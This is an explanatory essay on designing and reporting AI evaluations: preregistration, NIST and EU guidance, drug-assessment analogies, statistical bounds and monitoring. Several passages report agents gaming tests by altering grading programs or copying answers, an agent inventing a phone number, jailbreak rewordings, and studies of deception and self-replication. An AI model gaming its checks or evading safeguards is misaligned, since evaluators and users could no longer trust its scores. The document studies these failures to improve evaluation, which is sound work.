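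The scaffold study shows why evaluators should set the size of an important effect in advance. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points either way, and a scaffold whose effect fell within it would count as making no practical difference to safety. Two of the scaffolds lowered the safety score by about 0.8 points. With about 60,000 answers, even that small a change was statistically significant, but it was well inside the margin. Without a margin, a researcher could have used the same data to claim either that scaffolds harm safety or that they barely matter.

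### What current guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software poses the questions and grades the answers. The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

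The order matters because an evaluator who begins with a convenient benchmark may later adjust the objective to fit it. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers at Princeton University, goes through the draft's practices. The protocol (the full set of test procedures) follows the objectives and benchmarks, with documented settings such as the number of trials per question. Tracking and debugging come next, and the final practices cover statistical uncertainty, sharing data, and qualifying the claims.

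The Princeton researchers want the draft to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own work. They argue that two models with the same average score can differ in an important way, because one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different tasks each time. Fixing the number of runs in advance also stops an evaluator from repeating a test until the score looks good. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, reporting only the best of five adds about 3.5 points on average.

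The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on NIST's draft in July. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses outside evaluators and calls preregistration best practice. It defines this as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before starting to set up the model. Drafting a report before there are results forces the team to decide which comparisons and tables it will publish.

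NAAIMES doesn't expect evaluators to fix every setting in advance, because elicitation takes trial and error. Like AISI, it wants them to tune on some questions and score on others. It suggests using two to five questions for trying things out, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on separate questions keeps tuning from inflating the score, but the smaller sample makes the score less precise. If an evaluator reserves 25 of a benchmark's 100 questions for the final score, a result of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 79%. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and NAAIMES notes that the number of questions in a set matters more than its share of the total.

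In medical research, the SPIRIT standard specifies what a trial's protocol should contain before the trial begins, and CONSORT specifies what the report should contain afterwards. Both gained extensions for AI in 2020. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, SPIRIT-AI requires researchers to specify the system's intended use, its input data, how people will interact with it, and the plan for handling model updates. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the report, including the algorithm's version, the source of its training data, the policy on updates, and how people and the AI worked together during the trial.

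A reader can therefore compare the report with the protocol. The requirement on updates is especially useful for language models. A team could commit in advance either to freezing one version or to accepting updates and recording their dates. If it decided after an update, it could keep whichever data looked better. *Principles and Guidelines* cautions that both standards assume a medical setting and an intervention that stays the same, whereas most chatbots change.

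### How Europe sets the questions for new medicines

All of these standards let the evaluator choose the questions, but the European Union gives that choice to the governments that will use the evidence. Since 12 January 2025, new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments, have required a joint clinical assessment, which reviews how well a treatment works compared with the alternatives. Drugs for rare diseases will join in 2028 and all other new medicines in 2030. The joint report doesn't recommend whether to pay for a drug, which each country still decides.

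The questions take the PICO form of population, intervention, comparator and outcome. *European Joint Clinical Assessment PICO Scoping Process* (2025), by employees of the drug company MSD, describes how the countries agree on them:

1. An assessor and a co-assessor draft a first set of questions.
2. They survey the member states, which say what they need and can propose other populations or comparators.
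3. The assessors merge the replies into as few questions as possible. They may go back to a country that is alone in asking for something.
4. The company receives the final scope, which is binding, and has 100 days to complete its submission, or 60 days for certain changes to an existing authorisation.
5. The assessors review the submission and publish a report, which officials should endorse within 30 days of the drug's marketing authorisation.

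*The PICO Puzzle* (2025), by employees of the German firm AMS Advanced Medical Services, emphasises that the questions should follow the member states' policy needs, not the available evidence. Suppose a company tested its drug against a placebo, but patients in Norway take an older drug. Norway can still ask how the two drugs compare. The company can't run a new trial in 100 days, so it may have to estimate the difference from separate studies.

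*The PICO Puzzle* reviewed public documents from 29 countries and found broad agreement on populations and outcomes but large differences over comparators. Norway and Belgium want the treatment that the new drug would most likely replace. Sweden and the Netherlands want the most cost-effective option. Slovakia accepts a comparator only if its health system pays for it and it makes up at least 20% of clinical practice. Each rule is reasonable, but a company free to choose among them could pick the one that gave its drug the weakest comparator.

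Letting every country ask questions can produce a very long list. The MSD team simulated the process for a first treatment for advanced lung cancer, with staff in its local offices representing 25 countries. They arrived at 67 questions, mostly because countries wanted separate answers for different tumour types and levels of the protein PD-L1. Earlier published exercises averaged 8 questions, but involved an average of only 7 countries.

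The figure of 67 probably overstates what a company would face. Company staff guessed what national agencies would want, no clinicians or patients contributed directly, and the official assessors might have merged more of the questions. MSD also has an interest in a shorter list, since it would have to answer the questions. Still, if 25 countries do want different comparisons, a short list would leave some of those countries without an answer.

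Companies usually plan their trials long before they receive the scope. The system therefore stops a company from choosing questions to suit its results, but it can't make the company run the right trial. The company has to predict what countries will ask. *The PICO Puzzle* concludes that companies can do this reliably from public documents, while the MSD team finds too few examples to predict the scope with confidence. The MSD team's caution seems more justified, because *The PICO Puzzle* relied on a review of documents and did not compare its predictions with real scopes.

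### What would carry over to AI

The same division of roles would work well here too. A hospital knows what its nurses do now, and a government knows which attacks it fears, so they are better placed than the developer to specify the comparator. They could also ask for a comparison the developer has never run. The developer would then have to provide the evidence or admit it has none, instead of leaving the question out.

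The timetable would not work for AI systems, because a company that updates its model every six weeks would release two more versions during the 100 days it had to answer questions about the first. But many AI tests are much faster than drug trials, so a one-week deadline may be enough for a benchmark. A trial with human participants could still take months.

General-purpose models also have no approved use, which is where a drug assessment starts. The MSD team ended up with 67 questions about a lung cancer drug, even though the drug has a defined group of patients. A model that people use for law, medicine and programming could generate thousands. No existing body has the authority to collect these questions from everyone affected and make the final list binding on AI developers worldwide.

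A more realistic version would fix the scope for a type of product instead of a single release. Hospitals, for example, could agree once a year on a list of comparators, patient groups and outcomes for AI note-taking tools. Developers would then have to use that list to evaluate every new version. The hospitals could reopen the list early if a product gained an important new function, such as suggesting prescriptions. This would keep results comparable between versions, and developers would know the requirements before they designed their studies.

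### Reasons to decide some things later

A plan can't list behaviour that nobody has imagined. In the App Store trial, the agent invented a telephone number, and probably no evaluator would have registered that outcome in advance. The EU's Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do, so a developer that ran only the tests in its plan would not comply.

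A problem the evaluator didn't plan to measure tends to look more common than it is in the data where it was first found. Suppose an evaluator reads 500 logs looking for anything odd and finds that an agent deleted a file in 4 of 20 database tasks. The evaluator has in effect searched dozens of categories, and one of them was likely to look bad by chance, so the 20% figure is probably too high. A new set of database tasks, with file deletion as a registered outcome, would give a better estimate.

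Evaluators also discover mistakes in their own plans. Gringras registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, then realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras added a suitable sycophancy test in an addendum to the registration and kept the old questions as a separate control, with 12,000 answers. When the first results suggested that the question format mattered, Gringras designed another experiment and froze its design before collecting data, but still labelled it exploratory in the paper because earlier results had prompted it. This labelling lets readers give more weight to the parts that were planned from the start. Few other studies offer such a record because, according to Gringras, preregistration is almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

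Broken test questions are another good reason to change a plan. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch corrected the set in June 2026, reducing it from 50 problems to 43, so older scores are not directly comparable with new ones. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50, a score of 40%, and the correction only removed seven problems. The same model's score would rise to 47% if it had failed all seven, or fall to 30% if it had solved them all.

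An evaluator who saved the model's answer to each problem can rescore those answers against the corrected set, but one who saved only the 40% score would have to test the old model again, if its developer still offers it. Leaving the errors in place would keep scores comparable, but the scores would then partly measure how often a model's answers match incorrect reference answers.

### What the logs can justify

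Someone usually has to read the logs to find out whether a task is broken. The logs record what the model received, what it did at each step and how the software graded it. Kirgis and colleagues collected errors that made scores too low or too high. A scoring bug in one of METR's test sets had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict marking on another benchmark had understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. Other agents scored points they hadn't earned by finding the answers in online blogs, copying a fix from a later version of the code, or altering the program that graded them.

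Kirgis and colleagues also read logs from τ-bench, an airline customer-service test, and looked at the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all five attempts. Because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, the test had understated this share by nearly 50% for leading agents. The measure is very sensitive to bad tasks because one wrongly marked attempt fails the whole task. Correcting the tasks was justified, and the logs let other people check that the faults were real.

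Checking only the failures for broken tasks can introduce a new bias. In an invented example, an internet provider requires its assistant to handle at least 85% of 400 test requests properly, and it handles 328, or 82%. The evaluator reads the 72 failures, finds that 16 came from broken tasks, and removes them. The score rises to 328 out of 384, or 85.4%, and the assistant passes. A colleague then reads the 328 successes and finds that 20 of those tasks were also broken, because the grader accepted almost any answer. Removing those as well lowers the score to 308 out of 364, or 84.6%, and the assistant fails again.

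NAAIMES advises evaluators to read failed and anomalous runs especially. This is a sensible way to find bugs quickly, but an evaluator who plans to change the score should look for the same faults in successful runs. NIST warns that spot checks can overlook infrequent cheating, and its AI centre built a tool to search old logs for it. Such tools also make mistakes, so NAAIMES recommends comparing their findings with human judgements on a representative sample.

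### Three ways to score cheating

Even when it's clear from the logs that a model cheated, an evaluator has to decide what to do with the run. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. All three estimates came from the same runs, and METR didn't consider them robust. If a safety policy required stronger protection above 40 hours, whether the model needed it would depend on the scoring rule.

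A smaller invented example shows how this can happen. An agent makes 100 runs, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 20 involve cheating. The evaluator has three obvious options:

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 70 of 100 | 70% |

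Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated changes the mix of tasks. Suppose 50 runs were on easy tasks, with 45 successes and 5 failures, and 50 were on hard tasks, with 5 successes, 25 failures and 20 cases of cheating. Removing the cheating leaves 50 easy runs and only 30 hard ones, for an overall score of 62.5%. If the agent had been honest in those 20 runs and succeeded as often as in its other hard runs, it would have scored about 53%.

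Medical researchers face the same problem when patients don't take their pills. Analyzing all patients in the groups to which they were assigned keeps the comparison fair. Researchers may learn more about the pill's own effect by analyzing only the patients who took their pills as directed, but those patients may differ from the rest, for instance by being healthier. Similarly, if one model cheats on the hard tasks and the other doesn't, an evaluator who compares only their honest runs may be comparing them on different tasks.

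The best rule depends on the claim. A customer who pays for working software gains nothing from an agent that rewrites the tests to make them pass, so cheating should count as failure. For a claim about what the agent could have done honestly, the first and last rows give the limits, because the agent might have solved anywhere from none to all of those 20 tasks. An evaluator worried about an agent escaping its restrictions should report the cheating as a separate result, since breaking into the grading program may be the skill of concern.

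Evaluators also have to define cheating before they can count instances of it. If the instructions never prohibited web searches, an agent that finds the answer online may not have cheated. NIST recommends closing loopholes, stating clear rules in the task instructions, and standardising what agents may do on each benchmark. Evaluators won't anticipate every trick, but a plan can specify how to treat those discovered later.

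### A dated plan with labelled amendments

Carro and colleagues propose a protocol that evaluators can revise. They define their goals, design the evaluation and make a project plan, then register it before collecting results. They can return to an earlier stage if something goes wrong. At the end, according to *PREP-Eval v1.0*, they write a final report that documents and explains every departure from the plan. With the safeguards against selective reading added, the procedure could look like this:

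1. Write a dated plan that covers the six items in the table above, and file it with someone outside the team. If the tasks are too dangerous to publish, a government institute can hold the plan in confidence.
2. Run a small pilot on questions that won't count towards the final score, and fix whatever it reveals.
3. Give the final version of the test a number, run it, and keep all the logs.
4. When a fault appears, check every run for it, including the successes and the runs of the comparator.
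5. Write an amendment that gives the date, the fault, the change, the reason, and which results the team had already seen.
6. Report the results under both the old and the new rule, and label any analysis that the team thought of later as exploratory.

A filing date alone is weak evidence that a benchmark plan came before the results, because a developer could run the test privately one afternoon and file the plan the next day. This would be much harder with a trial that recruits 150 people over several months. An outside evaluator can offer better proof by filing the plan before the developer gives it access to the model, as NAAIMES's definition in effect requires. A developer testing its own model could file the plan and then let an outside body choose the final questions.

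A team that has a week to test a model may not have time for the full procedure. A one-page plan with a comparator, a scoring rule and a threshold would still rule out the easiest forms of selection. Carro and colleagues think their protocol is particularly useful for small and medium-sized teams without an established way of working, which might otherwise discover halfway through that they never agreed on what would count as success.

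The internet provider in the example would publish 82% under the original rule and 84.6% under the amended one, and the assistant would fail under both. The decision would be harder if the amended score were 86%. Someone who doesn't know how the change affects the score should then judge whether the removed tasks were broken. If they were broken, the provider has a good reason to use the amended rule. If the reviewer is unsure, the provider should keep the original result and test the assistant again on new requests, with the corrected rule in place from the start.

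## Evidence about conditions that were not tested

Suppose the internet provider repairs its assistant and runs a new test, in which the assistant properly handles 360 of 400 requests that customers typed in English. The provider now wants to open the assistant to Spanish-speaking customers, who will send 10% of all requests, but it has no results for them. A dated plan and complete logs cover only the English test, so they can't show how well the assistant handles requests in Spanish. The provider has to test the assistant in Spanish, find a sound argument for applying the English result, or keep the assistant away from these customers until it has evidence.

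### What a clean test result can establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, names three requirements for predicting a system's behaviour in deployment from its behaviour in a test:

- Statistical sufficiency: the sample is large enough to tell a real difference from chance.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent those the system will receive in deployment.
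- Structural generalisation: good results extend beyond the particular items in the test, so the system hasn't merely learned to pass them.

A developer can check the sample size with simple arithmetic. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the harm rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the bound is 0.57%. A service that handles a million similar requests a year could therefore give about 5,700 harmful answers without contradicting the clean result.

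A benchmark of ordinary size can rule out common harms, so Kaur rejects the view that benchmarks are close to worthless. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without giving one. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100. These figures assume independent prompts, but test designers often write many prompts from one template. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the harm rate roughly doubles.

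A larger sample can't make up for the wrong inputs. If the assistant gives dangerous advice only in Spanish, a million English prompts won't reveal it. Developers can't use a clean result to limit their estimate of harm in deployment unless they have a reason to link the test inputs to the real ones. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other and about 0.06 with the real queries. This gap is expected because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most chatbot users aren't attacking anything. It matters more whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack prompts that could be used to check.

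Test results can mislead even when testers use the right kind of input, because the model may have only learned to refuse particular wordings. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur wants developers to report how much the results change when testers reword a request or use a new type of attack.

### Running the missing test

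Testing the assistant in Spanish is the most convincing option and is often cheap. The provider could run a pilot with Spanish-speaking customers or ask native speakers to write requests about common faults. Translating the 400 English requests would be quicker, but the translations would keep the phrasing and assumptions of English speakers.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Ten languages, three channels, four customer groups and two configurations make 240 combinations. Changing one condition at a time from a standard setup takes 16 tests, but would miss problems that arise only in combination, such as transcription software that makes errors with older Spanish speakers on the phone.

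Other missing tests would be dangerous to run. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the authors rated each study on several criteria, including whether its findings would carry over to real deployment. None of the studies achieved high external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test. The authors argue that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet would require letting the model attempt it.

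Weak evidence of such a danger therefore doesn't show that a system is safe. The review's ratings don't cover models released after mid-2025, but the obstacle to realistic testing remains.

### The European rule on similar models

The provider could instead argue that the assistant should do about as well in Spanish as in English. It would need evidence on the differences that could matter, such as how well the model understands Spanish and whether the provider's help pages are available in Spanish.

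The July 2025 text of the European Commission's Code of Practice formally allows developers to argue from similarity when a new general-purpose model resembles an earlier one. A developer may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, but must make the case separately for each risk.

The comparison starts from a safe reference model. Under Appendix 2.1, this model must either have reached the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and have its report with the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers know this about their own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

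Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
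3. No known difference between the models, including differences in tools or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. If the new model qualifies, its developer is exempt from several duties.

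| Duty | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Updating the report on a leading model every six months | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the model's report | If the model qualifies |

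The developer must still assess the model itself and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. The rule mainly removes outside scrutiny, so it relies heavily on the developer's own judgement of similarity.

Lightweight benchmarks are a weak basis for that judgement. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by about 36 points between two harnesses at the same reasoning effort. If a developer tested two models only in the less suitable harness, the models could get equal scores even though one of them could do much more in the other harness. The third condition offers some protection, but only against differences the developer knows about.

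Small increases can also accumulate, as they do when developers compare each release only with existing models. A successor that has completed its own assessment can become the reference for the next model, and neither appendix requires the developer to compare that next model with the original reference. Comparing every successor with both the latest reference and the original would show the total change.

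If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The Code's general duty to keep risks acceptable continues during that time.

### Models derived from an assessed model

Developers often make a new model by compressing an existing one or training it further. They can also change what a model can do by giving it new tools. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on the Code and written as if by a hypothetical company. It does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework. It has no separate rule for derived models, so they must meet the same criteria as any other new model.

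If they do, the company in the template may run lighter tests to confirm that the model stays within known limits. It may also reduce external evaluation and monitoring for the risks in question and simplify its reporting. It must still fully assess every risk on which the models are not similar, watch for unexpected behaviour, and revise its decision if new information emerges.

Models derived from the same original don't necessarily pose similar risks. A compressed copy that scores slightly lower on every dangerous task is a good candidate for lighter testing. A copy with further training on customer-service emails might have the same hacking skills but weaker refusals, so the developer needs to test its safeguards again. Giving the original model a web browser doesn't change its weights, but the Code lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update the model's report. METR's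 template similarly suggests lighter tests after each round of further training and before a model gets new tools.

### Comparing two models that nobody tested together

Sometimes the missing condition is a comparator. A government may want to know whether model A helps novices more than model B, when each developer has tested only its own model against web search. Drug companies have the same problem in Europe's joint assessments, where member states set the questions and can ask for a comparison that no trial made. *European Joint Clinical Assessment PICO Scoping Process* notes that new treatments can arrive faster than good data on the comparators. A company without a direct trial can submit an indirect comparison, which uses separate studies that share a comparator to estimate how two treatments differ.

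In an invented example, model A beats web search by 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. (The standard error measures how much chance would make the result vary if researchers repeated the trial.) In a separate trial, model B beats web search by 5 points, with a standard error of 3. The indirect comparison is then:

difference = 12 − 5 = 7 points

standard error = √(4² + 3²) = 5 points

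95% interval = 7 ± 1.96 × 5, or −2.8 to 16.8 points

The indirect estimate favours model A, but the interval for the difference is also compatible with B being slightly better. A reader who looked at the trials separately could easily miss this uncertainty, because A's gain over web search is statistically significant and B's is not. The indirect estimate is less precise than the estimate from either trial because it includes the random error of both.

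The calculation assumes that the two trials are alike in everything that affects how much a model helps. Randomisation makes groups comparable within each trial, but not between them. The trials might differ in their tasks, time limits or participants' skills. "Web search" might include YouTube in only one trial. Trials from 2025 and 2026 would also have used different versions of the web. The standard error doesn't account for any of these differences, so the interval could greatly understate the true uncertainty.

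Suppose the participants in A's trial were more skilled, and their success rate rose from 30% with web search to 42% with the model, while in B's trial the rate rose from 10% to 15%. A gives the larger gain in percentage points, but B multiplies the success rate by 1.5 and A by only 1.4. For a group that succeeds 20% of the time with web search, the predicted success rates are 32% with A and 25% with B if the differences stay constant, but 28% with A and 30% with B if the ratios do. The ranking therefore depends on whether the difference or the ratio is assumed constant, even with no random error.

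If both developers share enough data, an evaluator can reduce the problem by weighting or selecting participants so that the two groups have similar experience. This adjustment corrects only for characteristics that both trials recorded. If the decision depends on a small difference, a direct trial that randomly assigns people to A or B is much better.

### Forecasting an effect for different users

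The same problem arises with a single model and a new group of users. Suppose a trial finds that an AI system raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task from 5% to 10%. Nobody has tested it with experts, who succeed 40% of the time without it. The forecast for experts depends on which measure of the effect is the same for both groups.

| What stays constant | Result for novices | Forecast for experts with AI |
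|---|---|---|
| Difference between success rates | +5 points | 45% |
| Ratio of success rates | 2 | 80% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.947 | 43% |
| Ratio of the odds of success | 2.11 | 58% |

The trial on novices can't show which row is right, because all four fit its result equally well. If a safety policy required extra protection once experts succeeded more than half the time, that requirement would apply under only two of the four rows.

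*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* uses Russian roulette to explain why no single effect measure is always the right one to carry over to another group. The revolver kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived. Playing adds 16.5 percentage points to the risk of death in a group with a 1% risk of dying from other causes, but only 15 points in a group with a 10% risk, because more of that group would have died anyway. The risk difference changes even though the mechanism is identical in both groups, while the ratio of survival rates stays at five-sixths.

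For AI assistance, the best measure similarly depends on how the system helps. Suppose a task has two steps. Novices reach the second step 10% of the time and experts 80%, and both groups then pass it half the time. If AI ensures that everyone who reaches the second step passes it, novices' success rate rises from 5% to 10% and experts' from 40% to 80%, so the ratio of success rates stays constant. Suppose instead that AI helps one in 19 of the people who would otherwise have failed to succeed, for example by catching a mistake that anybody might make. Novices' success rate would still rise to 10%, but experts' would rise only to about 43%, as in the row for failure rates.

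Both explanations assume that the AI never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Experts might waste time checking its advice or follow a wrong suggestion, and then all four forecasts would be too high. An evaluator could examine the trial's logs to see where the AI helped novices, and ask a few experts whether they ever get stuck there.

The paper recommends measuring how often the outcome occurs without the treatment in the new group, then applying the effect measure likely to carry over best. A developer could do this by measuring how often experts succeed without AI, which is easier than running a full trial with them. It should also publish the success rates of both groups in the original trial. If a report gives only "AI doubles success" or "AI adds 5 points", readers can't calculate forecasts using other effect measures.

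### Bounding the worst case

A developer can sometimes draw a useful conclusion without knowing anything about the untested condition. The provider's assistant fails 10% of English requests, which will make up 90% of the total. Ignoring sampling error, its overall failure rate must be between 9%, if it handles every Spanish request correctly, and 19%, if it fails them all. That range may be narrow enough to decide how many phone staff are needed. But it doesn't show how often the assistant will fail Spanish-speaking customers, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. A range this wide is also useless for a severe harm that the provider could tolerate only once in a million requests.

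Another approach is to test under more dangerous conditions than the released system will face. If experts can't complete an attack with a large budget and no safeguards, a beginner using the released version probably can't either. This argument holds only if evaluators found nearly the best setup for an attacker and every difference in the released version makes the attack harder. The approach works less well for everyday behaviour, because a developer can't always tell in advance which setup is the worst. In Gringras's experiments, the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less so.

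A failed attack by a red team is informative only if the team would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Suppose a team gets harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the rate for acceptable models were 85% instead of 10%, failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to try their methods on a model known to be unsafe and publish the success rate, which almost no laboratory does. A hundred attempts that build on each other count as one trial because they aren't independent.

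For very rare harms, even a large set of fixed prompts provides little evidence. Suppose a developer fears a harm rate of one in 100,000 and wants to show that the true rate is half that. If 100,000 independent prompts produce no harm, the odds of the higher rate over the lower one fall by only about 40%. Kaur suggests that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other evidence.

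Since any of these bounds may be wrong, the European Commission's Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must take into account that capabilities may improve after the assessment, that evaluators may have missed part of what the model can do, and that people may get around its safeguards. The Code also mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments, but it doesn't set a size for the margin.

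In a hypothetical case, a company treats a score of 50% on a hacking test as its danger threshold, and its new model scores 40%. Random error could account for 5 points, and better scaffolds later added 8 points to the scores of earlier models. Adding both allowances to the score gives 53%, which is over the threshold. Treating them as independent errors gives a combined allowance of √(5² + 8²) = 9.4 points and a total of 49.4%, which is just under it. That method suits errors that can go in either direction and may cancel out, but later improvements in scaffolds usually raise the score. The simple sum is therefore the more cautious choice here. The company should choose its method before it knows the result.

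### Restricting use to what the developer tested

The provider could send all Spanish requests to its human staff. It would then need evidence that this restriction works, rather than a forecast of how the assistant performs in Spanish. If customers send 100,000 Spanish requests a year and the software fails to recognise 2% of them, the assistant will still answer 2,000. A restriction stated only in the terms of use would probably stop far fewer requests than the software would.

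The Code allows developers to limit a model's release through licences or usage restrictions when its risks are not acceptable. Developers can also begin with a small group of vetted users and expand access gradually. Such limits work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can see how people use it, and they do little once people can download the weights.

A restriction may also make Spanish-speaking customers wait longer for help, and if the provider never offers them the assistant, it will never collect the evidence needed to lift the restriction. The provider could avoid this with a supervised pilot, in which the assistant drafts answers in Spanish and a member of staff checks each one before the customer sees it. The pilot would test the quality of the drafts but not how customers would respond to unsupervised answers, so the provider would still need a limited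 trial without staff checks.

### Monitoring after release

Some conditions appear only after release. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires monitoring, for example through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. Unless the similarity rule applies, developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

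Monitoring works well for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. If the assistant keeps giving Spanish speakers a broken link, the provider will soon hear about it and can fix it. Rarer harms take much longer to discover. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and one in 20 of the people affected reports it. The provider would expect one report per 200,000 requests, after about 20 harmful answers. Receiving no reports in the first month might mean only that few people had used the service or that complaining was too difficult.

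Uuk and colleagues say monitoring is necessary but insufficient for the worst loss-of-control scenarios, because people may be unable to detect an incident, trace it to its cause or recover from it. A developer can't justify releasing a model that might cause such a scenario by promising to withdraw it if something goes wrong, since that may be too late.

A monitoring plan should therefore state what the developer will count, how many cases it expects to miss, and what result will trigger action. The provider could open the assistant to 1,000 Spanish-speaking customers, check a random sample of the conversations, and stop if it finds more than a set number of serious errors. Early customers may be more patient or better with technology than later ones, so the provider should repeat the check as the group grows.

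### What a report should contain

Whichever option the developer uses, readers need to be able to find the gap and judge the argument across it. The report should name each untested condition and give the reason for the gap, the bridging argument (the case for applying the existing results), and the evidence that would overturn that argument. The provider's report might contain these entries:

| Untested condition | Reason for the gap | Bridging argument | What would overturn it |
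|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers typing in Spanish | No records before launch | A failure rate of 11% on 200 requests that native speakers wrote | A failure rate above 15% in the first month |
| Spanish questions about electrical danger | Too few cases to estimate a failure rate | None, so staff answer these questions | Evidence that the software fails to redirect them |
| The supplier's next model | Not yet available | None, so the provider keeps the current version | An unannounced update by the supplier |

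Stating "none" when there is no evidence about an untested condition is useful, because readers then know that safety there depends on restricting the system's use and not on predicting its behavior. Giving the reason for each gap also helps them distinguish a test that was impossible from one the developer didn't want to pay for.

The European Commission's Code requires much of this. Under Measure 7.2, a developer's report to the AI Office must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable, give details of the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update the report. Under Measure 7.3, the developer must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. However, neither measure explicitly requires a list of untested conditions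 with a reason for each. The public may see only a summary, which the developer has to publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Once the relevant duties apply, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to give instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy established in testing, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or lead to risks. Unlike a confidential report to a regulator, the instructions reach people who can act on them. But describing foreseeable circumstances doesn't necessarily reveal which conditions went untested. A provider might describe how bad lighting affects a camera without mentioning that it tested the camera in only one country.

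Other standards, such as STREAM for chemical and biological evaluations, aim to improve the reporting of tests that developers did run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that combines information about models, benchmarks and test runs, and traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it can distinguish a score on a whole mathematics benchmark from a score on only its algebra questions, so readers can see which part nobody has reported on.

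The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not check it against another party's. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures describe public reporting, and developers may hold more complete records privately.

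Cards like these can show that a report omits a setting or that a benchmark has no result for a model, but they can't identify a condition that no benchmark covers. Kaur's template for clean red-team results comes closer to doing so because it covers how far the test inputs are from each type of real use, which claim the result supports, and whether the harm is too rare for testing to rule out. A developer that combined this template with the four entries in the provider's table would tell readers how strong the result is and what its limits are.

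### Whether any list can be complete

A critic may object that no list of untested conditions can be complete, because nobody could list every language, task, tool and type of user, let alone their combinations or uses not yet invented. The developer writes the list, and could fill it with harmless gaps while leaving out a serious one. A long list might even reassure readers by making the developer look thorough.

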